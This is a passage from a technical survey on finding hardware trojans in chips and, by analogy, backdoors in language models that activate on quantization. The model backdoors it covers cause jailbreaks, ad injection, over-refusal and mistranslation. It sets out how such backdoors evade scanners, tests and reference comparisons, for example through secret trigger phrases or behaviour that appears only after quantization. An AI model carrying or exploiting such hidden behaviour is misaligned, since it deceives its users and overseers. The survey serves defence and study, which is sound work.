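where *p*ᵢ is the probability that signal *i* takes its rare value and *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. The first signal's probability drops out because the tests already produce its rare value *N* times. With *N* = 1,000, *c* = 1 and every probability at 0.1, a two-signal trigger fires about 100 times, a four-signal trigger once, and a six-signal trigger only 0.01 times. The method therefore weakens rapidly as triggers get longer.

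Chakraborty and colleagues tried MERO on eight benchmark circuits with between 1,010 and 6,500 internal signals, using large random samples of possible trojans. The table gives average results. A trojan counts as detected only if a test triggers it and the resulting wrong value reaches a point where a tester can see it.

| Test set | Two-signal trojans triggered | Two-signal trojans detected | Four-signal trojans triggered | Four-signal trojans detected |
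|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck-at fault tests | 74.6% | 58.1% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random tests | 98.8% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Fault tests do badly on four-signal triggers. MERO's advantage over random tests is much smaller than its advantage over fault tests, and on two of the eight circuits random tests triggered more of the four-signal trojans. MERO's main benefit is that it needed fewer tests, about 14,500 on average instead of 100,000. It also did better on trojans that count events before acting. On three larger circuits, its average detection rate fell from 93.6% for trojans with no counter to 87.7% for those with 32 counting states, while the rate for random tests fell from 92.6% to 78.2%.

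However, these trojans were not especially well hidden. The sample included triggers made of four signals that each take their rare value 20% of the time. If the signals are independent, all four will do so together about once in 625 tests. A careful attacker would choose a much rarer trigger. Trojans are also harder to trigger in larger circuits. *DETERRENT* (2022) reports that MERO triggered only 0.2% of trojans in a MIPS processor. A later method, TARMAC, looks for groups of signals that can all take their rare values at once and generates a test for each group. It improved on MERO by a factor of 71 on average. A third method, TGRL, uses reinforcement learning and did better than TARMAC.

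Triggers that require a sequence of events remain difficult to test for. *COVERT* (2026) describes test programs for off-the-shelf processors and reports an experiment on an open-source processor, where each trigger consisted of several internal events in succession. Coverage varied by module and was only about 60% in the part that fetches instructions.

All these methods assume that a rare trigger consists of rare signals, which isn't always true. Dupuis and colleagues paired signals that are easy to set to either value and simulated a million random inputs. About 2.5% of the resulting triggers never fired, even though each had an input that would fire it. A defender has to consider every such combination because an attacker needs to find only one.

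### Covering small groups of inputs

Fern also studied a case where rare signals don't help guide testing. A chip that encrypts data with AES first mixes in a secret key, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can reliably control only the 128 bits of the original message, which are all equally easy to set.

Her solution assumes instead that the trigger is small, because a circuit that compares many bits uses a noticeable amount of area and power. If the trigger uses at most *k* of the *n* available bits, the tests should include every combination of values for every group of *k* bits. Each test covers one combination for every group. With four inputs and groups of two, there are six groups with four combinations each, but the five tests 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 cover all 24.

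The number of tests in her construction is

C(*n*, ⌊*k*/2⌋) + C(*n*, *k* − ⌊*k*/2⌋ − 1),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 128 inputs, the formula gives the following.

| Largest trigger covered | Tests needed | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 8,256 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 8 bits | 11 million | 11 seconds |
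| 16 bits | 1.5 trillion | 18 days |
| 32 bits | about 10²⁰ | over 3 million years |

If the trojan activates only after the same pattern has appeared *m* times, the tester must run *m* times as many tests. Cutting the power regularly in normal use can limit *m*, because it resets the trojan's counter.

Random tests would hit any particular 32-bit trigger among 128 bits in 72 minutes on average, but guaranteeing a hit on every possible 32-bit trigger would take millions of years. The guarantee also provides little assurance against triggers that are larger than expected. In Fern's comparison, a test set that covers every 8-bit trigger would catch only 4.9% of 16-bit triggers, while the same number of random tests would catch nearly all of them. Her guaranteed-coverage sets contain only inputs with certain numbers of ones, so they leave much of the input space untested. She suggests combining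 these sets with random tests.

Even for 8-bit triggers, random testing comes very close to the guarantee with about a thousandth as many tests as the guaranteed set. There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ combinations of eight positions and a value for them. The probability that 12,000 random tests all miss a given combination is (255/256)¹²⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹, so the chance that they miss at least one combination is below two in a million.

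### Searching for logic that tests never use

Engineers can also use the trigger's rarity to look for the trojan. If a trojan never activates during testing, some part of the design has done nothing useful in those tests, and a program can search for that part. This approach needs no trusted copy of the design, so it suits a buyer of third-party IP.

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI). For each pair of signals in which one depends on the other, the algorithm checks whether the two were equal in every test. If they were, it flags the circuitry between them, because a plain wire could have replaced it without changing any test result.

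Some flagged circuitry will be legitimate, so the researchers' system, BlueChip, replaces flagged circuitry with hardware that calls a software routine whenever the removed part would have acted. The routine carries out the processor's instruction another way. BlueChip stopped all three attacks the researchers tested and slowed the processor only a little.

FANCI, a later tool that doesn't need test runs, estimates how often changing each wire would change the signals that depend on it, and flags wires with almost no influence. For instance, in a circuit that checks for one exact 32-bit value, a single input bit matters only when the other 31 match, which happens about once in two billion random cases.

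*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) looks for unnecessary inputs rather than unused circuitry. It records which combinations of inputs to each part of the design occurred during testing. It then assumes that every other combination could produce any result, and checks which inputs the logic no longer needs. Suppose an output normally depends on two data signals but changes when two other signals are both 1, which never happened in the tests. Once VeriTrust ignores that untested case, the two other signals have no effect on the output, so it reports them as possible trigger inputs.

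Zhang and colleagues placed 33 published trojans in an open-source chip design and ran the design's 17 existing test programs. VeriTrust flagged all 33 and added about 35% to the running time. UCI missed several, including four of the nine trojans inserted directly into netlists. VeriTrust can also flag harmless inputs, because real tests never exercise all of a design's normal functions, so engineers must check its list by hand. Its guarantee covers only trojans that add behaviour through extra inputs and leave the normal functions intact. Zhang and colleagues rely on ordinary testing to catch trojans that damage a normal function.

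Trojan designers soon found ways to evade these searches. Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers had already shown how to generate trojans that evade UCI. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) reports that VeriTrust and the analysis of wires' influence both miss trojans with more complex triggers that depend on a sequence of events. A clean result from one of these tools is therefore evidence against the kinds of trojans it was built to find, but much weaker evidence against a trojan designed by an attacker who has studied the tool.

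The idea transfers poorly to neural networks. A source model has no idle backdoor to find. A quantized model that misbehaves only on a secret input might have one, but the backdoor may share weights with the model's normal abilities. VeriTrust's method of ignoring untested cases would also be of little use, since any set of test prompts leaves out almost everything a user could type.

### When ordinary prompts are enough

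A few dozen prompts can be enough to expose a transformation-triggered backdoor that needs no secret input. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues described earlier, the weakest content-injection attack succeeded on 16% of prompts after quantization. If each suitable prompt independently has a 16% chance of revealing the behaviour, the chance that 30 prompts all miss it is 0.84³⁰, or about 0.5%.

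More generally, a tester who wants the chance of missing a behaviour to be at most *ε* needs

*n* ≥ ln *ε* / ln(1 − *p*)

prompts, where *p* is the success rate. The lowest over-refusal rate in the same experiments was 10.9%, which would require 46 prompts for the same 0.5%. For the lowest jailbreak rate, 78%, four prompts would be enough. A behaviour that appears on only 1% of prompts would need about 530, which is still a small job for a computer.

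These figures assume that the tester notices the behaviour. A single mention of McDonald's in a long answer about lunch wouldn't alarm many people. If the tester investigates only after two odd answers, the chance of missing the 16% attack in 30 prompts rises from 0.5% to 3.6%. Over-refusal is harder to recognise, because models without a backdoor also refuse some harmless requests. Running the same prompts through the source model, which is a trusted-reference method, would help.

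The prompts must also suit the behaviour being tested for. Harmless questions won't reveal a jailbreak, and neither harmless nor harmful questions would reveal that a translation model confuses friend and foe, as models did in Dardini and colleagues' experiments. An attack might also succeed on half the prompts about one subject and on none about any other, so a tester learns less from 30 similar prompts than from 30 varied ones. Seo and colleagues' rates are averages over three quantization formats, so a user should test the format they intend to run.

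### When the backdoor still needs a secret phrase

Testing the deployed model with ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that also requires a secret input, such as the three-word phrase in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. A million such prompts would probably not have triggered the backdoor in those experiments.

A tester who knew that the trigger was three words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, would still have 8 trillion phrases to try. At ten prompts a second, this would take about 25,000 years. The tester could pack many phrases into each prompt, much as Fern's tests cover many groups of bits at once. A prompt of about 1,000 words contains nearly 1,000 three-word sequences, which would cut the time to roughly 25 years. But the trigger might not work when surrounded by nonsense, and the attacker could choose a longer phrase.

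Neural networks are easier to test than chips in one respect. When a circuit checks for an exact value, a tester can't tell that 31 of 32 bits are right. A network's internal values change gradually as its input changes, so a partly correct trigger may already shift the output toward the attacker's intended result. Some backdoor scanners, which look for signs of a trigger without knowing what it is, use that shift to guide their search.

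### What quantization does to backdoor scanners

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether scanners still work after quantization. They used two image classifiers, one for everyday objects in ten categories and one for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Both had a backdoor that made the classifier choose the attacker's category when a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. The backdoor was already active at full precision, so the experiment did not test whether scanners can find a backdoor that quantization activates.

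Pandey and Ye ran five defences on each classifier at full precision, at 8 bits and in a simulation of 4 bits.

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push every image into a given category. A category that needs an unusually small change is suspicious.
- Activation Clustering checks whether the network's internal values for a category fall into two separate groups, which might be clean and tampered images.
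- Spectral Signatures looks for a single strong pattern in those internal values that could mark tampered images.
- STRIP blends each image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously certain.
- Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that stay quiet on clean images and might serve only the backdoor. This is the nearest of the five to the chip searches for unused logic.

With two classifiers and five defences, there were ten attempts at each precision. The next table gives the results.

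| Precision | Backdoors detected | Attack success rate, objects / signs | Accuracy on clean images, objects / signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (32 bits) | 2 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 8 bits | 0 of 10 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 90.8% / 96.0% |
| 4 bits (simulated) | 1 of 10 | 91.0% / 99.3% | 52.7% / 95.6% |

The overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% after quantization to 8 bits, while the backdoors worked as well as before. The drop came from only one of the five defences, Neural Cleanse. The other four detected no backdoors even at full precision.

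Pandey and Ye attribute those four failures partly to using standard settings without tuning. Another likely reason is that Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and STRIP look for tampered images in the data, and the testers had only clean images. That is realistic, since someone who downloads a model seldom has examples of the attacker's trigger.

Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the full-precision object classifier because the attacker's category scored 215.6, against a median of 282.1. It failed at 8 bits, where every category scored exactly 27.9. Pandey and Ye explain that rounding creates flat regions, where a search that relies on gradual changes has no direction to follow.

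Identical scores suggest that the search received no useful signal. But rounding alone may not be the cause, because 4-bit rounding is much coarser and Neural Cleanse still caught the backdoor in the 4-bit traffic-sign classifier. It missed the one in the 4-bit object classifier, but that model had lost too much accuracy to be useful. The simulated 4-bit models ran rounded weights in full-precision arithmetic, while the 8-bit models used special low-precision operations. If those operations blocked the search, testers might be able to restore detection by running the rounded weights in full-precision arithmetic during the scan. The experiment doesn't settle this, and it covered only one attack, one network design and two datasets, so it gives only a rough idea of how scanners behave in general.

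Pandey and Ye advise users to run scanners before quantization. This is sensible for an ordinary backdoor, which is already present at that point, when the scanner works better. But if the backdoor is transformation-triggered, users would be scanning a model that doesn't yet have the behaviour. Pandey and Ye also advise validating defences on the exact configuration that will run. This suits the threat better, but a scanner that stops working at 8 bits would give false reassurance there too.

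The results don't carry over directly to language models, which are harder to scan. Neural Cleanse can try 10 or 43 categories in turn, but a language model can produce any text, so a scanner has no short list of behaviours to search for. It also can't adjust a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel. A high detection rate on full-precision language models would not show that a scanner works on quantized ones, so its developers would need to test it on quantized models with known backdoors, including backdoors that were absent before quantization, and on clean quantized models to count false alarms.

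## Comparison with a trusted reference

A tester who has only a suspect chip or model must work out what each output should have been. If they also have a version they believe is sound, they can compare the two and investigate the differences, even if they don't know what an attacker might have hidden. Chip engineers call the sound version a golden model, and they often struggle to get one. The user of a quantized model can usually use the source model as a candidate reference, but it comes from the person they have reason to distrust.

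### Golden chips and golden designs

The reference may be a design or a physical chip. A golden design is a layout, netlist or piece of code that engineers believe to be clean. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) defines a golden chip as one known to work as specified and to have no malicious modifications. Engineers need a physical reference for properties that a design file doesn't fix exactly, such as power consumption.

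It is hard to know that a chip is golden. A company that distrusts its foundry must distrust every chip the foundry delivers, so it has to take some of them apart. A laboratory removes the packaging, then photographs the chip and strips it away layer by layer. According to Hensoldt Cyber's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a supply-chain study published by Germany's Cyberagentur, this can take several months for a complex chip. The process is expensive and usually destroys the chip. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) gives the expense as a reason golden chips are often unavailable. Engineers can measure a chip before they destroy it and keep the measurements as a reference, but they can't be sure that the other chips in the batch are the same.

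Buyers of circuit blocks and finished processors are worse off because they have no design of their own to compare with. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls a golden reference "especially infeasible" for third-party IP. *COVERT* points out that existing detection methods need a golden design, a full view of the suspect design or the freedom to modify it. A buyer of an off-the-shelf processor typically has none of these.

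References can also be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of hardware fuzzing (testing chips with large numbers of generated inputs), describes a tool that looked for undocumented processor instructions. The tool compared a processor with a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions, and most of the instructions it flagged were due to errors in the disassembler. Some tools therefore compare several references without assuming that any of them is correct, so that one faulty reference can't determine the result.

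### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few public studies that compare finished chips with their design files. The researchers used four chips, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, that one of them had designed earlier and had a foundry manufacture. A red team made small changes, and a blue team tried to find them without knowing what or where they were.

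Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so the red team altered the design files instead. This creates the same mismatch between chip and file as altering the chip would. Chips like these consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps. Each chip differed from its altered file at ten random positions. At four of them the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and at the other six it had a different type of logic cell from the one in the file. Altogether the red team changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001%.

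The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible. They photographed it with a scanning electron microscope, joined the pictures and lined them up with the design file. To find added cells, a program looked for vias, the small vertical connections that logic cells contain, in places where the file showed filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's picture with a picture of another cell with the same label. Where different cell types looked alike, it compared only their via patterns.

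Puschner and colleagues report these results:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
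| Hours of computation | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the smallest chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. That rate is low, but someone still has to check each alarm. On the 28-nanometre chip, an analyst would have had to separate seven real changes from 360 false alarms. Dust and debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, and at 28 nanometres one speck can hide a whole row, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

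A few days per chip is not much for a product that took months to design. The equipment is a bigger obstacle. *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the project by Walendy, e7p and Becker, reports that an ordinary computer can do the analysis but the imaging requires an advanced laboratory. Inspection also destroys the chip, so a company can check only a sample of the chips it receives.

The red team chose its positions at random, whereas an attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out how hard to see a replacement could be. Their method, which compares the exact positions of vias, found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study missed. It raised fewer false alarms than the first study at 90 nanometres (30) and 28 nanometres (91), slightly more at 40 nanometres (16), and more than 5,000 at 65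 nanometres, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

They also found pairs of cells in all four libraries that do different things but look almost the same from the back of the chip. At 28 nanometres, five pairs had identical via patterns. Better microscopes would therefore not have solved the whole problem, because comparing vias cannot tell these pairs apart. Designers can avoid this problem by not using those cells, so that any found on the chip do not belong there. When Dorschel and colleagues banned nine cell types from a 28-nanometre processor design, its area grew by 0.013%.

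All of this assumes that the original design is sound. Puschner and colleagues say so, and Dorschel and colleagues exclude dishonest employees, corrupted design tools and malicious third-party IP. If a vendor has sold the design house a circuit block containing a trojan, the trojan is in both the layout and the chip, and even a perfect comparison finds no difference. Comparing weights also misses a transformation-triggered backdoor, because every weight in the quantized file is a correct rounding of the source weight. The user has to compare how the two models behave to find the backdoor.

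### Proving that two designs behave alike

Chip engineers can also compare behaviour, and before manufacture they can often use mathematical proof to do so. Equivalence checking tries to prove that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every possible input. Companies routinely use it to confirm that the synthesis program turned their code into a netlist without changing its behaviour.

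The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins their outputs into a combined circuit called a miter. If circuits *A* and *B* each have *k* outputs, the miter computes

*m*(*x*) = (*A*₁(*x*) ⊕ *B*₁(*x*)) ∨ … ∨ (*A*ₖ(*x*) ⊕ *B*ₖ(*x*)),

where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and ∨ gives 1 if anything it joins is 1. The miter's output is therefore 1 exactly when the circuits disagree somewhere. TU Graz's *Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes the remaining steps. The checker writes the miter as a logical formula, puts the formula into a standard form and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent. If some do, the solver returns them, and the engineer has an input that exposes the difference.

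Suppose the code specifies *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), and synthesis produces (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*). The two agree on all eight inputs, so the solver finds no input where they differ. If someone had cut the netlist down to *a* AND *b*, the solver would return *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1.

The main weakness of testing is that random tests have practically no chance of hitting an exact 64-bit trigger. But a solver can often find one quickly, because it works backwards from the difference to the values that would cause it.

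Large circuits are too hard to compare in one piece. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) describes the usual approach. The checker first simulates both circuits and records which internal signals seem to match. It then proves these matches one at a time and merges each proven pair, which leaves a smaller problem. Some arithmetic circuits remain difficult even when they are small.

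Equivalence checking covers the middle of the design process better than its ends. Hensoldt Cyber lists both commercial and open-source tools for comparing register-transfer code with a netlist, but only a commercial one for comparing a netlist with a layout. For comparing a written specification with code, it found only research papers. A finished chip must be reverse engineered before it can be checked. Equivalence checking can also miss trojans that use don't-care values, as Fern's trojans showed. As with the microscope, the proof is only as reliable as the trusted design.

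### What could serve as a model's reference

For a quantized model, the natural reference is the source model. The attacker made it, so it isn't golden in the chip engineer's sense, but the attacker also needs it to pass inspection. It therefore has to behave well on any input that testers are likely to try, and its outputs on those inputs show roughly what the deployed model should output. The vendor of a poisoned circuit block supplies no such reference, because the trojan is in the block from the start.

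An attacker can't easily evade both a test of the source model and a comparison of it with the deployed model. Suppose the source model misbehaves on a share *p*ₛ of the test prompts and the deployed model on a larger share *p*_d. Testing the source reveals *p*ₛ, and comparing the two models reveals a gap of at least *p*_d − *p*ₛ. Together these are at least *p*_d, so one of them must be at least half of *p*_d. If the deployed model misbehaves on 80% of the prompts, then either the source misbehaves on at least 40% or the gap is at least 40 percentage points. To keep both numbers small, the attacker must make the deployed model misbehave rarely or only on prompts that nobody tests.

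In Seo and colleagues' experiments, the full-precision models rarely showed the planted behaviour, so nearly all of it would have shown up as a difference between their outputs and those of the deployed models. A comparison is most useful when the deployed model's answer looks reasonable on its own. A tester who can't read Ukrainian won't notice that a translation has swapped friend and foe, but may notice that the two versions of the model produce different translations.

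The source model is a reference only for the inputs the tester tries, and it may have other faults or hidden behaviour that quantization doesn't affect. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* assumes the defender has the source model and can calculate how quantization shifted each weight. It warns that its method doesn't guarantee protection against ordinary backdoors that are already active at full precision.

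Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a well-known one. A user who trusts the original model's developer can quantize the original with the same program used on the suspect model and measure how much it changes. The result could serve as a baseline for how much quantization changes a clean model of that design. The original can't show what the suspect model should answer, because it lacks the later training.

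Another quantized version of the suspect model is a weaker reference. Other researchers have proposed validating a model across several compression schemes, much as hardware fuzzing compares several references without trusting any of them. Dardini and colleagues object that even with this validation, certifying the source model doesn't establish how the deployed one behaves. Comparing several references works better for processors, because different teams wrote the references and probably made different mistakes, while all the quantized versions of a model come from one source. Disagreement between versions is a good reason to investigate, but Zhan and colleagues' attack worked in most of the configurations they tested, so two versions could easily agree because both have the backdoor.

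### Why exact agreement is the wrong test

A miter built from a source model and its quantized version would output 1 for nearly every input. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and rounding the weights shifts almost all of those probabilities slightly. Testers therefore need to know how much change is normal.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this for 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. Both versions received the same text, and Felicio counted how often their most likely next token differed. This share was close to the average total variation between the two models' predictions, which at a single position is

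TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|,

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the two versions give to token *v*. If the source gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, and the quantized model gives them 55% and 45%, the total variation is 0.05. An average of 0.05 over a text means that roughly 5% of the top choices change. The median ratio between the two numbers was 1.05.

Felicio's figures also give a rough estimate of how many top choices change in 4-bit models made with simple rounding. The share that changed was about κ√KL, where KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of predictions and κ depends on the model and the text. With the median KL of 0.108 for these models and κ between 0.13 and 0.57, about 4% to 19% of the top choices would change. In a long answer, one changed word can change everything after it, so even untampered versions of a model will often write different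 texts.

Quantization also changes final answers. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization changed 265 of 9,000 answers (about 3%) to questions about images, while accuracy barely changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantization changed 2–4% of answers on a general knowledge test, and that some quantization settings changed 12–30% of answers on a test of mathematical word problems.

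These innocent changes follow a pattern that testers can use. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that answers tend to change when the model's two leading options were nearly tied. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) finds that most changes occur in answers that had low confidence before quantization. In Felicio's measurements, compression narrowed the gap between the leading options about as often as it widened it. An ordinary quantized model therefore changes its answer mostly when the options were close, and the changes go in both directions. If a source model is almost certain to refuse a request and its quantized version is almost certain to comply, that deserves much more attention than a dozen changed words.

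Testers shouldn't rely on the pattern too heavily, though. In one quantized version of a small Llama model, the social-bias study found that 41% of the answers to 32 questions about one social group switched between biased and unbiased, mostly in the same direction, although nobody had planted the change. Ordinary quantization can therefore cause a one-sided change on a narrow subject, so a baseline from a clean ancestor would be valuable. The measurements also come from ordinary models, so they don't show how clearly a manipulated one would stand out.

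### PrecisionDiff

In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which two versions of a model disagree, whereas differential testing usually starts from a fixed set of prompts. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, runs the same weights at two precisions. It adds text to the end of a harmful request and adjusts that text, guided by both versions, until the higher-precision version refuses and the lower-precision one complies. It makes up to 500 attempts per request.

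PrecisionDiff was tested on five open models of 7 or 8 billion weights, using 50 harmful requests. The main comparison covered four of the models in two 16-bit floating-point formats (BF16 and FP16) and two integer formats (INT16 and INT8). The table shows the share of requests for which PrecisionDiff found a disagreement.

| Model | BF16 refuses, FP16 complies | BF16 refuses, INT16 complies | INT16 refuses, INT8 complies |
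|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 68% | 64% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 96% | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 94% | 91.5% | 100% |

None of these models had a planted backdoor, so the detection rates also show how often two copies of a clean model can be made to disagree. A tester who treated any disagreement PrecisionDiff found as a sign of tampering would wrongly flag every model in the table. With a limit of 200 attempts, the tool made the BF16 copy refuse and the FP16 copy comply on 62–92% of requests, and did the reverse on 52–72%. When Wang and colleagues loaded both copies at the same precision, the outputs were identical bit for bit, so the difference in precision caused the disagreements.

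The requests behind the lowest BF16–FP16 rate also carried text that the tool had tailored to produce the disagreement. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude from that rate that changing the precision alone lets more than two thirds of harmful requests past a model's safety training. With up to 200 attempts per request, random changes to the added text produced a disagreement on only one of the 50 requests for Vicuna and none for Llama-2. A standard jailbreak search that tested only one precision produced disagreements on 50% of requests for Vicuna and 8% for Llama-2.

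For finding backdoors, then, plain prompts are a better choice than optimized ones. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, which used prompts that nobody had tailored, quantization increased the share of harmful requests fulfilled by at least 63 percentage points in models with a planted jailbreak. If an unmanipulated model changed its answer on 5% of such prompts, a set of 20 would produce one change on average, compared with about 13 or more for the manipulated models. The 5% is an assumption, and a tester would have to measure the actual rate for the quantizer in use, because Wang and colleagues' random search compared two 16-bit formats, which are much closer to each other than either is to a 4-bit format.

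The tester also has to decide what counts as a difference. Two long answers will usually be worded differently, so a program has to compare something more stable, such as whether the model refused, which companies it mentioned or what a translation means. Wang and colleagues judged refusals from the first sentence of each answer. That works for jailbreaks, but it would miss an answer that starts normally and ends with an advertisement. Testers can compare answers without knowing the right one, but they still need some idea of which behavior might change.

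### When the comparison fails

Some users have only a ready-made quantized file, because the publisher never released the source. They are much like the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor. If the file is presented as a version of a well-known model, they can download that model from its developer, quantize it themselves and compare the two. This is a good test because the reference doesn't come from the publisher under suspicion. Otherwise they have to examine the file without a reference, and Pandey and Ye note that researchers have evaluated most backdoor defences only on full-precision models.

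Even when the original model is available, it may be too large to run on the target device. Dardini and colleagues describe field devices with 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory, on which people use quantized models because the originals are too large. The comparison then has to be done beforehand on a bigger machine, whose hardware or software may run the quantized file slightly differently than the device does.

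Comparison fails in a more basic way when a backdoor responds to a secret input. If the source model already has a backdoor triggered by a certain phrase, and the backdoor survives quantization, the two versions agree on every prompt, including those with the phrase. If the behaviour needs both quantization and the phrase, as in one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the versions differ only on prompts that contain the phrase. Similarly, the quantization-activated image classifier in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* misbehaved only on images with the attacker's mark. Comparing versions would make the misbehaviour obvious once somebody found the trigger, but it doesn't help much in finding it.

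The table above suggests that, for most requests, a search like PrecisionDiff's would find an innocent disagreement long before it found the attacker's phrase, and it has no way to tell which it has found.

Merging and fine-tuning are harder to check because they are meant to change the model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents wants different answers afterwards, so a difference from the source is no longer suspicious in itself. The company could compare only behaviour that the training shouldn't affect. If it trained the model on invoices, for example, the model should still refuse to help with a crime. This test can still mislead, since ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training by accident. A better baseline would be a clean ancestor fine-tuned on the same documents, though this requires doing the training twice. For a merged model, testers could compare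 the result with each of its source models. Behaviour that appears in none of them would be worth investigating, although new behaviour is sometimes the reason for merging.

Pruning is closer to quantization. Its users want a smaller model that behaves like the original, so the original remains a sensible reference.

### Proving a bound on the difference

Equivalence checking has a counterpart for quantized networks that doesn't demand exact agreement. Instead of proving that two networks always give the same output, a program tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. For a source network *f*, its quantized version *g*, a range of inputs *R* and a tolerance *ε*, it tries to show that

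|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ *ε* for every *x* in *R*.

*QEBVerif* (2022) presents a sound and complete method for this. Sound means that any bound it reports as proven holds, and complete means that, given enough time, it can settle every case it was designed for.

The earlier toy model, which refuses a request when its weight times the danger score exceeds 1.1, illustrates how a bound can be used. Quantization rounds its weight from 0.23 to 0.2, so for scores between 0 and 5, the two versions' results differ by at most 0.03 × 5 = 0.15. Both versions therefore make the same decision whenever the source's result is more than 0.15 away from 1.1. The request that changed from refusal to compliance had a score of 5 and a source result of 1.15, which is too close to 1.1 for the guarantee to apply.

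Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to pruned networks in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. They look for a guarantee that depends on the network's confidence and covers large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen examples. A confidence-based guarantee suits honest compression, which mostly changes low-confidence predictions.

A proof of this kind would cover every input in the range, including triggers that nobody has thought to test, so a tight enough bound would rule out a backdoor that needs both quantization and a secret input. It would not rule out a backdoor that is already active in the source model, because both versions would respond to the trigger in the same way.

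The methods work only for small networks so far. Researchers have mostly applied them to simple image classifiers and control systems with at most a few thousand neurons, and *QEBVerif* leaves other activation functions and architectures to future work. A language model has billions of weights, a more complicated structure, and long sequences of words as inputs.

Bounds also become loose as networks grow. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and its weights have been rounded to steps of 0.1. The average rounding error is 0.025 per weight. On a random input the errors mostly cancel, and the neuron's result shifts by about 1. On the worst possible input they all add up, and it shifts by about 100. A proof has to allow for the worst input to every neuron or show that earlier layers can never produce it, and showing that takes more computation with each layer. If the neuron's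 normal results lie between −10 and 10, a bound of 100 on the shift is too loose to rule out any change within that range.

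## Side-channel fingerprints and ordinary variation

Testing a chip and comparing its outputs can reveal a trojan only if it changes those outputs. A trojan whose trigger never fires leaves every output correct, but its transistors and wires still affect the power the chip draws, the time its signals take to arrive and the electromagnetic field around it. Engineers can measure these quantities, which they call side channels because they carry information about the inside of the chip without being part of its output. Code-breakers had already used side channels against encryption hardware.

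A trigger needs a connection to each signal it responds to. *Hardware Trojans II* (2018), a set of University of New Mexico course slides, points out that these connections add capacitive load. The gate driving the signal must supply more charge each time the signal changes, so the signal rises and falls more slowly. A payload usually sits on the path of the signal it will corrupt, so the signal passes through an extra gate even when the payload isn't changing its value. Both delays are present even if the trojan never activates. The trigger's gates also switch as their inputs change, which uses a little power and adds to the electromagnetic field around the chip.

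### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

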